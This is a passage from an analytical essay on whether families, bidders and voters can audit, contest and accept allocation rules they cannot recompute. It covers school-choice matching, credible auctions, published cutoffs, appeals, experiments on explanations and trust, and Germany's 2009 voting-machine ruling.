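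The wording that confused these models was a version of the menu description, the approach that worked best for people learning about deferred acceptance. An institution whose participants use AI assistants would therefore need to test its instructions on the assistants as well as on people. It would also need to repeat the tests when new models appear, because these eight models' results don't show how a later model will respond.

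## Whether people can audit and contest what they cannot recompute

Someone who makes the right choice under a rule can still be harmed if the operator makes a mistake or is dishonest. A family that can't recompute its child's school place may want to check that the announced rule has the properties the district claims, that the district ran that rule, and that the child's result is right. These checks need different evidence, and an institution can pass one while failing another.

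### False claims about honest reporting

Participants usually have to take somebody's word that honesty is their best strategy. Participants in the US medical match and in Google's advertising auctions were given this assurance when it was false, apparently by mistake.

At the time, the medical match used a form of deferred acceptance in which hospitals proposed to graduates. Suppose Ruth prefers Ash Hospital to Birch Hospital and Omar prefers the reverse, but Ash prefers Omar and Birch prefers Ruth. If both graduates list both hospitals honestly, each hospital proposes to its favourite and each graduate gets their second choice. But if Ruth lists only Ash, the procedure rejects Birch's proposal to her. Birch then proposes to Omar, Omar rejects Ash in favour of Birch, and Ash proposes to Ruth. She gets her first choice by leaving off a hospital she would have accepted. In 1998 the program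 switched to a procedure in which graduates propose.

Google sold several advertising slots at once, and each winner paid the next-highest bid for each click. Unlike in a second-price auction for a single item, a bidder could earn more by bidding less than a click was worth to her. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks a day and the second slot brings 90. Each click is worth $10 to Ruth, and her rivals bid $8 and $2 a click. If she bids $10, she gets the top slot at $8 a click and makes $200 a day. If she bids $5, she gets the second slot at $2 a click and makes $720 a day.

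An expert could have refuted either claim with an example this small, but most graduates and advertisers aren't experts, and their own results would not have revealed the error. Claims about a neural network are harder to refute because finding a profitable lie may take a long computer search.

### How many people it takes to catch a departure

Even a well-designed rule protects people only if the operator follows it. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, quote an inspector general's audit of more than 18,200 admissions to Chicago's public elementary schools. Nearly 6,900 admissions failed the audit. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, but one principal had improperly admitted her four children, a niece and a nephew.

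*Credibility in School Choice* (Sirguiado and Xie, 2026) collects similar cases. In 2020, a new computer system in Gothenburg, Sweden, measured the distance to schools incorrectly and produced nearly 450 wrong assignments. In 2015, officials in Washington, D.C., let seven politically connected families bypass the school lottery. After this became public, a new head of the school system bypassed the lottery for his own daughter.

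Grigoryan and Möller measure how many participants would have to pool what they know to prove a departure from the announced rule. Each person knows their own report, such as a ranked list and priorities, and their own result. A group can detect a departure if the announced rule could not have produced its members' results, whatever everyone else reported. A rule's auditability index is the smallest number n such that, for any reports and any departure, some group of at most n people can detect that departure. Only very restrictive rules score 1, so the best realistic score is 2. The worst is N, the total number of participants.

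Serial dictatorship scores 2. Suppose Jane chooses before Omar and wants Ash, but the operator gives Ash to Omar. Jane's list and Omar's result are enough to prove that the operator broke the rule. Immediate acceptance also scores 2. If a school rejects one student and admits another who ranked the school lower, or who ranked it equally but had lower priority, the two students can show this by comparing their lists and priorities.

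Deferred acceptance scores N, as an example with three students shows. Ruth ranks Ash first, then Birch, then Cedar. Omar ranks Birch first, then Ash, then Cedar. Jane ranks Cedar first. At Ash, Omar has the highest priority, then Jane, then Ruth. At Birch, Ruth has the highest priority, then Jane, then Omar. Deferred acceptance should give all three students their first choice, but the operator sends Ruth to Birch and Omar to Ash.

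Ruth and Omar can't prove the announced result wrong by comparing lists, even though they would discover that each prefers the other's school. The result would have been the same if Jane had applied to Ash first. She would have displaced Ruth, who would have displaced Omar at Birch, who would have displaced Jane at Ash, sending her to Cedar. Only Jane knows that she never applied to Ash. If she compares lists with just one of the others, they can't prove anything either, because the third student might have ranked their assigned school first.

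The same example works with any number of students, so in a city the size of New York it could take all 68,000 applicants to expose a departure. Top trading cycles is about as hard to audit. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) reports that some departures from it stay hidden unless someone has nearly all the lists and priorities.

A rule can therefore be good at encouraging honesty and bad for auditing:

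| Procedure | Is it strategy-proof? | People needed to expose the hardest departure |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | No | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | All |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Nearly all |
| Sealed auction, winner pays own bid | No | 2 |
| Sealed second-price auction | Yes | All |

In a second-price auction, a winner who pays $35 can't be sure that somebody else bid $35 without hearing from every other bidder. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and so knows the price is right, and a higher bidder who wrongly lost can find out by comparing bids with the winner.

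The index also matters to professional auditors. If an auditor sees a random 90% of the records, the sample has about an 81% chance of including a particular pair of people. But if exposing a departure requires everyone's records, the auditor cannot expose it with that sample. A low index also protects privacy, because a dispute may require revealing only two people's reports.

The scores describe the departures that are hardest to detect, and favouritism is often easier to detect. Under deferred acceptance, if an official gives Omar a seat at a school Ruth wanted, and Ruth had higher priority there, the two of them can together prove that the official broke the rules. But Omar has little reason to help, so Ruth may need the district to publish the information.

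Sirguiado and Xie study what each student could detect alone, assuming that priorities are public. They count only departures from the rule that make at least one student better off. If students can see the entire assignment, deferred acceptance is the only one of the four common procedures they compare under which some student can always detect such a departure. A student who sees someone with lower priority admitted to a school they wanted more than their own knows that the operator broke the rule. Any departure that doesn't produce this evidence makes some students worse off and none better off, like the swap between Ruth and Omar.

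They also find that immediate acceptance is always less credible than deferred acceptance, although it does better on Grigoryan and Möller's index. Under immediate acceptance, Ruth might see a student with lower priority get a place at her favourite school and assume that the student ranked it higher than she did. She can't check this without comparing her list with the other student's.

The advantage of deferred acceptance depends on what the district discloses. Sirguiado and Xie find that top trading cycles is more credible when families see only their own child's result, which is closer to normal practice. Many districts break ties by lottery. If they keep the lottery numbers private, they can still do favours under deferred acceptance, even when everyone can see the whole assignment.

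*Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2022) defines auditability differently, as a challenger's ability to disprove a false result by proposing one alternative assignment and learning only how each person compares the two. Top trading cycles meets this definition when school priorities are fixed and known. Exposing a departure from top trading cycles may therefore require information from many people, but each needs to reveal very little.

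All of these measures assume that people know the rule. If a school district kept its neural network secret, all 68,000 families together couldn't work out what the network should have produced, even if they pooled their information. If the district released the network and gave an independent auditor the families' lists, the auditor could rerun it and compare the results. The auditor wouldn't need to understand the network, but would need the exact version the district used and any random numbers it drew on. The district could publish a digital fingerprint of the network file before families applied, so that the auditor would notice if anyone replaced the file later.

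### What families can check with a cutoff

A published cutoff lets a family check its own result without persuading anyone else to share information. Suppose a school that admits by points publishes a cutoff of 72. Ruth has 75 points and listed the school, but the district placed her at one she ranked lower. This can't happen under deferred acceptance, because the school would have taken her ahead of the student with 72. Ruth can complain without knowing whether the district recorded her score as 57, published the wrong cutoff or departed from its rule.

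A result can pass this check even when an official has cheated. Suppose Omar has 72 points and should get the last place, but an official raises a friend's score from 60 to 85. The friend takes the place, and the cutoff rises to the next score up, 74. Omar sees that his score is below the cutoff and concludes that the school was right to refuse him.

Hakimov and Raghavan's *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* distinguishes verifiability, which means students can tell whether the district computed their placement correctly, from transparency, which means they can tell whether it used the promised procedure at all. The district can provide verifiability by publishing cutoffs or by replacing the single ranked list with a staged procedure, in which students name one school at a time and learn from their own experience which schools turned them down.

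Transparency requires both public cutoffs and a suitable staged procedure. Hakimov describes the threat as a corrupt designer who switches the procedure or gives students false information. In Hakimov and Raghavan's model, no such designer can escape detection if the district uses both measures. They also found strong support for the measures in a laboratory experiment, and they show how to use them with deferred acceptance, immediate acceptance and top trading cycles.

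Hakimov and Raghavan's result is more encouraging than Grigoryan and Möller's finding that some departures from deferred acceptance are hard to detect even if the district publishes cutoffs, the whole assignment and everyone's rankings. Grigoryan and Möller assume that students submit complete lists, while Hakimov and Raghavan also change how the district collects the information. The drawback of their method is that a city would have to take tens of thousands of families through several rounds.

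Families can use cutoffs to check decisions only if schools admit students in order of a score the families can see. A neural network that assigned every child at once might reject Ruth with 75 points and accept Omar with 72 because this let more children get their first choice. The district could instead have the network score each child for each school and then run ordinary deferred acceptance, so that families could compare scores with cutoffs. But Ruth would still not know why the network gave her 75 points rather than 80.

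Cutoffs can also be ambiguous when a school has more than one kind of place. Top high schools in China typically reserve at least half of their places for students from particular middle schools, to help those from weaker ones. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, describe a 2025 dispute in Shenzhen. A family reportedly discovered that a reserved place had gone to an ineligible student from their daughter's middle school, when they thought it should have gone to her.

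Each high school publishes one cutoff for open places and another for each middle school's reserved places. A student who meets both cutoffs can't tell which kind of place they hold unless the rules specify which. Suppose a high school has one open place and one reserved for Ruth and Omar's middle school. Ruth has 710 points and Omar has 680. Jane, from another middle school, has 700.

| Order of filling places | Open place | Reserved place |
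|---|---|---|
| Reserved first | Jane | Ruth |
| Open first | Ruth | Omar |

If the school fills the reserved place first, Ruth takes it, though she would have got in anyway, and the reservation helps nobody. If it fills the open place first, the reservation helps Omar. When a school reserves places for several middle schools, it needs a more complicated procedure than filling places in a fixed order.

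Hu and Zhang compiled the procedures of 35 major Chinese cities and found wide variation. Some cities fill open and reserved places in separate rounds, which shows students which kind they got but can force them to choose between a safe place now and a better one later. Hu and Zhang prove that essentially only two forms of deferred acceptance let students check both their school and their kind of place while rewarding honesty. They recommend the one that uses a reserved place only when a student couldn't win an open one. Students still have to take the published cutoffs as true, so they wouldn't catch the official who changed a friend's score.

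### Auctioneers who could gain by lying

An auctioneer often has a financial reason to break the rules. In 2020, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li defined a credible auction as one in which the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in ways bidders wouldn't detect. They proved that, under standard assumptions, an auction that maximizes revenue from a single item can have at most two of three desirable properties: being sealed (everyone bids once), strategy-proof (bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them), and credible.

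| Auction with the best minimum price | Sealed | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clock | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Ruth values an item at $90, Omar values it at $60, and both bid those amounts in a sealed second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Ruth should pay $60, but the auctioneer can invent a bid of $89 and charge her that, and she has no way to know. If winners pay their own bids instead, an invented bid can't change the price, but bidders have to guess how far below their true values to bid.

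In a clock auction, the auctioneer can also invent a rival bidder, but doing so lowers the average revenue. When Omar quits at $60, the auctioneer could sell to Ruth immediately for $60. If the auctioneer instead pretends that someone else is still bidding until the price reaches $70, Ruth might quit first. The auctioneer knows only that she values the item at between $60 and $100, so the chance of losing the sale is one in four. Lying therefore brings in an average of 75% of $70, or $52.50, which is less than the $60 from an honest sale even if Ruth never detects the lie.

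The theorem covers only auctions of a single item, but it points to a problem with neural auctions. GemNet, for instance, computes each bidder's prices from the other bids, so a bidder offered a painting for $40 can't tell whether the seller raised the price from $30. An independent auditor could check by rerunning the network on the sealed bids. Grigoryan and Möller mention work on cryptographic protocols, some of which could make auctions more transparent without revealing the bids.

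### Letting machines check

Software can check some claims more reliably than a person can. To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks whether each step follows. AI systems can now write long proofs of this kind. A school district could publish a checked proof that its procedure is strategy-proof, and families could rely on it even if nobody at the district understood the proof.

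Somebody still has to understand what the theorem states. The definition of strategy-proofness fits on one line, but it may guarantee less than families assume. A theorem that treats each child separately doesn't apply to parents who want two children at the same school, just as a theorem about owners of one television station would not have applied to owners of several.

Limits on the number of schools students can list create a more common gap. Sirguiado and Xie cite a finding that over 80% of centralised systems for primary and secondary schools have such limits. London's limit is six. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof when students can list every school they would accept, but not when the limit forces them to leave some off. A family whose six favourite schools are all very popular might do better to replace one of them with a safer choice. A proof that assumed unlimited lists would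 pass the checker, but that family would be wrong to rely on it.

A proof about a procedure also does not show whether the district ran it. Someone has to confirm that the program on the district's computer matches the one in the proof, that the data are right, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. Proving a theorem about deferred acceptance, for example, would not have revealed Gothenburg's faulty distances.

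Some guarantees can be checked without looking inside a neural network. In Maruo and colleagues' hybrid, the network sets the order in which people choose without access to their rankings, so one proof of strategy-proofness covers every possible network. Other claims depend on what a particular network has learned. To confirm that better grades never lower a child's chance of a place, an auditor would have to analyse that network or test it on many cases. Tests could miss an exception, and analysis is difficult. Kong and colleagues audited a neural auction in detail but didn't produce a rule that bidders could use to check a price.

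### Scrutiny or better excuses

AI can also help people read an agency's records and question its reasons. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2026 essay that AI could make bureaucracy more open to scrutiny. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel replied that Caputo's argument assumes agencies show the reasoning they actually used. He thinks the public mostly sees formalities while officials make decisions elsewhere. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may produce "better-looking justifications rather than better decisions".

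Broughel's main example is the US procedure for making regulations, which requires agencies to invite and consider public comments. In a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. Broughel argues that a detailed comment used to be useful evidence that its sender had a real stake and relevant knowledge, because it took a lot of effort to write. AI makes such comments easy for anyone to produce, so agencies may start to discount them all. Fabrication was already a problem in 2017, when nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake, according to New York's attorney general.

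Caputo accepts that agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Caputo thinks AI could also change agencies' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee decisions directly.

In an early example of citizens using software this way, Brazilian activists launched a program called Rosie in 2016 to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). Rosie published its findings so that people could examine them. Page adds that such tools empower citizens only if they serve the individual user and no company or interest group can quietly bias them.

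Checking an expense claim is easier than checking the reasons for a decision. A school district could have a language model write every disappointed family a polite, plausible letter, even if the letters had no connection to how the network made its decisions. Suppose Ruth's letter says she lost her place because she lived too far away. An auditor could change her address to one next door to the school, leave everything else the same and run the network again. If she still didn't get in, the letter would be misleading. But the auditor would need access to the network, and if Broughel is right, a district probably has little reason to offer it unless someone with power over the district insists.

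### Appeals that change other people's results

To appeal successfully, a person who catches a mistake still needs a reason to dispute the result and a remedy that somebody can carry out. The reason might be that the district used a wrong fact, misapplied its rule or adopted an unfair rule. A family can check its own address and score, but it can hardly argue that a rule is unfair without knowing which facts the rule uses and how much each one counts.

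Remedies are difficult because one child's place depends on everyone else's. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three students and two schools that have one place each. Ruth and Omar both rank Ash first and Birch second, while Jane lists only Birch. Ash would normally take Ruth ahead of Omar, but Omar claims special priority there, perhaps because a sibling attends. Birch ranks Omar first, then Jane, then Ruth.

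If the district accepts Omar's claim, he gets Ash. Ruth applies to Birch, which prefers Jane, so Ruth ends up with no place. Then Ruth discovers that Omar's sibling left Ash last year, and she appeals. If the district corrects the record and runs deferred acceptance again, Ruth gets Ash, Omar moves to Birch and Jane loses her place:

| Student | Original result | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
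| Ruth | No place | Ash |
| Omar | Ash | Birch |
| Jane | Birch | No place |

One false fact changed all three results. Jane loses most from the correction, though she did nothing wrong and may already have bought the uniform.

The district could let everyone keep their place and add a seat for Ruth at Ash. That is probably the kindest solution for one mistake, but schools might not have room after an error like Gothenburg's. The district could also give Omar's place to Ruth and leave Jane at Birch, much as English authorities have withdrawn offers from families who gave false addresses. Omar would then have no school, even though Birch ranks him above Jane. If the claim was an honest mistake, that would be a harsh punishment, and Omar would have grounds for his own appeal.

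It is better to find mistakes before students are given places they could lose. Bansal and colleagues propose that a school check an applicant's claim during the matching procedure, and only when the claim could change whom the school admits. This gives the same assignment as checking every claim in advance, and in their main simulation it needed 76% fewer checks. Checking only the students who are about to receive places isn't enough, because a student who ends up without one may have used a false claim to displace somebody earlier in the procedure.

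Some appeals will still come after the results. Under deferred acceptance, the district can show Jane each step. Without the sibling priority, Omar lost his place at Ash to Ruth and applied to Birch, which ranks him above Jane. If a neural network assigned every place at once, the district could correct Omar's record and run the network again, but it might have no steps to show Jane. She would learn only that she lost a place because another child's record changed.

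## Whether acceptance depends on understanding

Jane might accept losing her place even if nobody can explain why, or reject a decision that the district explains well. An institution is legitimate in the empirical sense when people believe they should accept its decisions, whether or not it has the moral right to make them. If people accepted only what they understood, they would resist an opaque rule however good its results were, and supporters of a legibility requirement would have a practical argument as well as moral ones.

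### What school boards chose

School boards have had to guess which procedures parents would accept. After more than a year of community meetings, a Boston task force recommended top trading cycles, which it thought gave families more choice than deferred acceptance. On 20 July 2005, the city's School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance instead.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), who advised the city on the decision, describe it in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, gave two main reasons for preferring deferred acceptance. He said families shouldn't be able to trade sibling priority, because it applied to one particular school. He also said trading made the procedure harder to explain, and parents might go on thinking they had to game the system. The economists doubted the second reason, because parents should be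 advised to rank schools honestly under either procedure.

The committee was asked whether anyone would mind if two families traded priorities and a third child lost a place to someone with lower priority. At first it seemed nobody would, but as more people joined the discussion, the city decided against trading. Some of those people may have rejected top trading cycles, the method that allows such trades, because they understood how it worked.

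New Orleans adopted top trading cycles in 2012, trained staff to explain it and switched to deferred acceptance a year later. Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues (2017), in *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice*, report three reasons for the switch:

- The district wanted more schools to join, including selective ones that might otherwise try to admit students outside the system.
- Private schools were joining through a state voucher program, and the state education department thought rejected families might be able to sue if a child with lower priority got in.
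- Parents found the procedure hard to understand, and staff found it hard to tell them why another child had got a place.

Under deferred acceptance, staff could tell a parent that the place went to a child with higher priority. The parent could accept this explanation of the result without knowing how the procedure works.

In simulations with 1,196 applicants, switching from top trading cycles to deferred acceptance only slightly reduced the average number of students who got their first choice, from 772 to 762. But it eliminated cases in which a student lost a place at a preferred school to someone with lower priority, which happened to 158 students under top trading cycles.

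Parag Pathak, an economist who worked on both studies and has advised many school districts, concluded in 2016 that "transparency is paramount". He thought ease of understanding mattered as much as formal properties in choosing a mechanism. Neal and Root (2023), in *The Provision of Information and Incentives in School Assignment Mechanisms*, interpret this largely as a call for families to know that honest ranking is best and to get a single final offer that gives them no reason to suspect favouritism. A district could do both without teaching anyone the algorithm.

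Pathak drew on his own work with districts and on accounts from other countries. These sources are good evidence of what officials feel they can defend in public, but they don't measure whether parents accept a procedure more readily once they understand it.

Parents in New Orleans still misunderstood the system after the switch. Education Next's *The New Orleans OneApp* reports that applicants for kindergarten and ninth grade in 2013–14 listed only 3.1 schools on average, although they could list eight and had nothing to gain by listing fewer. Many of the parents researchers interviewed thought a short list would force the district to give them one of their favourites. But 315 families who listed fewer than eight schools got no place in the main round, and about half of them later applied to schools they had left off. A later brief from the Education Research Alliance for New Orleans was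 still correcting parents' mistaken strategies.

Some residents also distrusted the system for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. One parent said it would be great "if we had better choices". Only 22 of the 90 schools on the 2015–16 application had an A or B from the state, and some of the most popular schools had stayed out of the system. Explaining deferred acceptance more clearly wouldn't have helped with either problem.

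### Voting and budgeting rules

Voters often use rules they couldn't apply themselves. In ranked-choice voting, they rank the candidates. Officials then repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those votes to each voter's next choice until someone has a majority. In an exit poll during New York City's 2021 primary, 95% of voters said the ballot was simple to complete, and 78% said they understood ranked-choice voting very or extremely well. Some voters apparently found the ballot simple without feeling they understood the system well.

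Voters' confidence is an unreliable measure of how accurately they mark their ballots. In *Ballot Marking Errors in Ranked-Choice Voting* (2023), Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found that 4.8% of voters in a typical American ranked-choice race marked their ballot incorrectly, for instance by giving two candidates the same rank. Officials could still count most of these ballots, but they rejected votes for marking errors about ten times as often as in ordinary races.

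Zurich has elected its city council since 2006 under a rule that is much harder to calculate. The rule gives each party its fair share of seats across the whole city while keeping the number of seats in each district fixed. Suppose a city has three districts with one seat each, and 100 people vote in each district:

| District | Red votes | Blue votes | Blue votes × 1.3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
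| North | 60 | 40 | 52 | Red |
| East | 55 | 45 | 58.5 | Blue |
| West | 65 | 35 | 45.5 | Red |

Red leads in every district and would win all three seats if the districts were counted separately. But Blue has 40% of the city's votes, which entitles it to 1.2 seats, or one after rounding. Officials therefore multiply Blue's votes by a number that gives it exactly one seat, such as 1.3. Zurich has more parties and several seats in each district, so a computer has to find one number for each party and another for each district. Once officials publish these numbers, anyone can check the result with a calculator.

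Other parts of Switzerland have adopted the rule, including the canton of Schwyz after a referendum in 2015. Many voters evidently accept a method they couldn't carry out by hand. But understanding the method could make someone like it less. A Red voter in East who followed the calculation would learn that the district's seat had gone to the party with fewer votes there.

The "method of equal shares" is a recent rule for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose ten residents have $1,000 to spend. Six want a football pitch, five of those six also want a cycle path, and the other four want a reading room.

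| Project | Cost | Votes | Usual rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football pitch | $480 | 6 | Funded | Funded |
| Cycle path | $450 | 5 | Funded | Not funded |
| Reading room | $400 | 4 | Not funded | Funded |

The usual rule spends $930 on the same six people and nothing on the other four. Equal shares works differently:

1. Each resident gets an equal share of the budget, $100, which can go only to projects they voted for.
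2. The pitch costs its six supporters $80 each, so the city funds it and they have $20 left each.
3. The cycle path's five supporters have only $100 left between them, so they can't afford it.
4. The reading room's four supporters still have $100 each, which is exactly enough.

This leaves $120 unspent, and cities add a step to use up leftover money. With thousands of voters and dozens of projects, nobody could do the calculation by hand, but a city can explain the idea in one sentence: everyone controls an equal part of the money.

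The Polish town of Wieliczka and the Swiss city of Aarau both used the method of equal shares in 2023. In Aarau it funded 17 projects, whereas the usual rule would have funded 7. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2024), Joshua Yang and colleagues reported that people who voted on imaginary projects in a laboratory found equal shares fairer than the usual rule. Evangelos Pournaras and colleagues studied the Aarau vote in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) and concluded that residents preferred proportional methods like equal shares and regarded them as legitimate without needing very technical explanations.

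These studies are encouraging for people who would allow complex computation behind simple choices. But the method of equal shares has a purpose people can grasp, and it usually gives more of them something they voted for. A neural network might offer neither advantage, so its designers can't assume residents would accept it as readily.

### Outcomes, voice and explanations

The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case that people care about how authorities reach decisions as well as whether the decisions go their way. In 1984, his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports that people who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, which made them more likely to obey the law. Surveys like this can't fully establish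 cause, because people who already trust the police may see the same treatment as fairer.

In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, published in 1990, an experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, others could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to affect the decision, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those with no say did. Being heard therefore seems to matter to people even when it can't change the result.

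*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) found more support for government algorithms that came with notice, an explanation, a chance to be heard and human supervision. Whether people found an algorithm fair and acceptable depended most on the policy area.

Other researchers have tested explanations separately. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two imaginary Dutch-style cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than giving people access to the algorithm did, although the effects varied between the cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China, where explanations also increased trust, but access mattered too.

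The largest of these experiments on explanations shows how much depends on what the explanation contains. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a daycare place, a university application and a refugee's request to move. They varied the reasons in the letter and whether a person or a computer had made the decision. People then rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating, compared with a letter that gave no reason:

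| Reason in the letter | Decision by a person | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria and what caused the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

When people received no reason for a decision, or only a general one, they rated automated decisions about half a point lower than human ones. Reasons specific to the case reduced the difference to about 0.2 points. But a reference to "applicable regulations" also improved the ratings, although people learned nothing from it.

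Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, got a very different result. They told each of 929 people that an AI was dividing up work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. Some people saw no explanation, some saw a short list of the factors the AI considered, and some saw a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. These differences had no overall effect on fairness ratings, trust or acceptance. Whether people got what they had asked for had the largest effect on all three.

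Esch and colleagues had expected explanations to matter more to people who didn't get what they wanted, but found evidence against this, too. Earlier research had suggested otherwise. In 2016, René Kizilcec found that students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. Giving them more detail, including the raw marks, removed the benefit. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues report that in voting, explanations often have the most effect on people whose least-preferred candidate won.

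The results may differ partly because the studies used different kinds of explanation. Henning and Langenbach's most effective letters gave a reason for one applicant's result, while Esch and colleagues described the system in general terms before anyone knew their result. Participants in the Esch study were also playing for their own results, so the outcome may have mattered more to them than to people reading somebody else's letter.

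In a further experiment, reported in *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied 329 people who were assigned university course topics. The process was identical for everyone, but some were told that a lecturer had chosen their topic and others that an AI had. Their view of the allocation depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who they thought had chosen it. People may likewise have voted for Democratic AI's rule partly because of what it paid them.

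None of these experiments isolates the effect of understanding. Henning and Langenbach asked people how understandable they found each decision, and those who found it clearer also tended to find it fairer. But people may call a letter clear because they agree with it. In the daycare case, a mother who received the most detailed letter read that she had no place because the centres she had chosen were full. She could understand that and still not know why other children had got in.

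Researchers could test whether understanding affects acceptance by teaching one group how a rule works until its members passed a test like the one Gonczarowski and colleagues used. A second group would get an equally long and friendly presentation that taught them nothing about the rule. If both groups then received the same results and accepted them equally often, the attention they got from the researchers would explain their acceptance better than understanding would.

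### Trust in bad rules and distrust of good ones

People may accept a decision because it came with a reason, even a poor one. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies". For a large job, that empty reason made no difference, but a real one, being in a rush, raised agreement from 24% to 42%. Parents with a child's school place at stake may therefore be harder to satisfy with an empty reason than people reading about an imaginary case.

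Misleading explanations can still fool people when the decisions are real, though. For *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a bail-decision model that used race and gender, then produced explanations that closely matched its decisions without mentioning either. They report that these explanations made law students much more willing to trust the model.

Even honest explanations may work mainly by creating goodwill. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. Every kind of explanation raised trust, and the paper suggests that people may simply have appreciated the effort. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed people in France, Germany and Italy about six systems. Non-technical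 explanations made people slightly more willing to let the systems decide, mostly by improving attitudes towards the systems and less by changing beliefs about them.

Human supervision can also reassure people too easily. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to judge how fair sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions were. People thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a person's, but the difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the reviewer barely looked at it. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token supervision makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

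Distrust can be just as misleading. Researchers have repeatedly found that some people prefer human judgment even after seeing an algorithm do better. The New Orleans parents who tried to outwit deferred acceptance distrusted it, even though honesty was their best strategy.

Acceptance is good evidence that a rule is good only if people accept good rules much more often than bad ones. Suppose a well-written letter persuades 80% of parents to accept a good rule and 75% to accept a bad one. Someone who thought the rule was equally likely to be good or bad, and then learned that a randomly chosen parent accepted it, should raise their estimate of the chance that it is good only from 50% to about 52%. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by attaching the same explanation to a sound rule and a rigged one.

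Officials still have practical reasons to care about acceptance, because parents who distrust a matching procedure may misreport their preferences or leave the school system. A district can survey parents to find out whether they distrust the procedure, but it needs audits and outcome data to find out whether their distrust is justified.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, human review removed the difference in perceived fairness among white participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among Black liberals. A district that reported only its overall approval rating could miss a group whose doubts were well founded.

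## What the law already demands, and how a requirement could be written

If parents' approval can't show whether a rule is sound, somebody needs a right to check it. Courts and legislatures in several countries have created such rights, mostly for voting machines and for software that makes decisions about individuals. These rights differ in what has to be understandable and to whom.

### Counting votes without an expert

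In Germany's 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts used electronic machines, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009) reports. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and produced totals at the end of the day. Two people challenged the election, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) agreed with them that the machines were unconstitutional. It reasoned as follows:

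1. Parliament gets its authority from elections, and other state bodies get theirs through parliament.
2. People can have well-founded trust in an election only if they can check that it followed the rules.
3. Elections belong to all citizens, so checking them is a task for citizens as well as officials.
4. Each citizen must therefore be able to check the essential steps reliably, without special technical knowledge.

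A voter could see that the machine had registered a vote, but not whether it had stored the right one. A recount would only have read the same memory again. The court also worried that one faulty program could change votes on every machine that ran it. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a machine's memory chip in under five minutes.

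The machines' defenders pointed out that a federal institute had tested sample machines, that local authorities kept the machines secure, and that election fraud was a crime. The court held that none of this made up for citizens' inability to check the count themselves. Only specialists can evaluate technical tests, which take place long before anyone votes. Even publishing the source code would do little to help citizens check the count.

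The court would accept a machine that also printed a paper record, which voters could check before casting their votes and anyone could count later. It didn't think faster results justified giving up public checks, since the constitution doesn't require a result soon after the polls close.

The court let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence that the machines had gone wrong and gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place. No federal election has used them since, although the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* notes that the judgment doesn't ban voting computers in principle.

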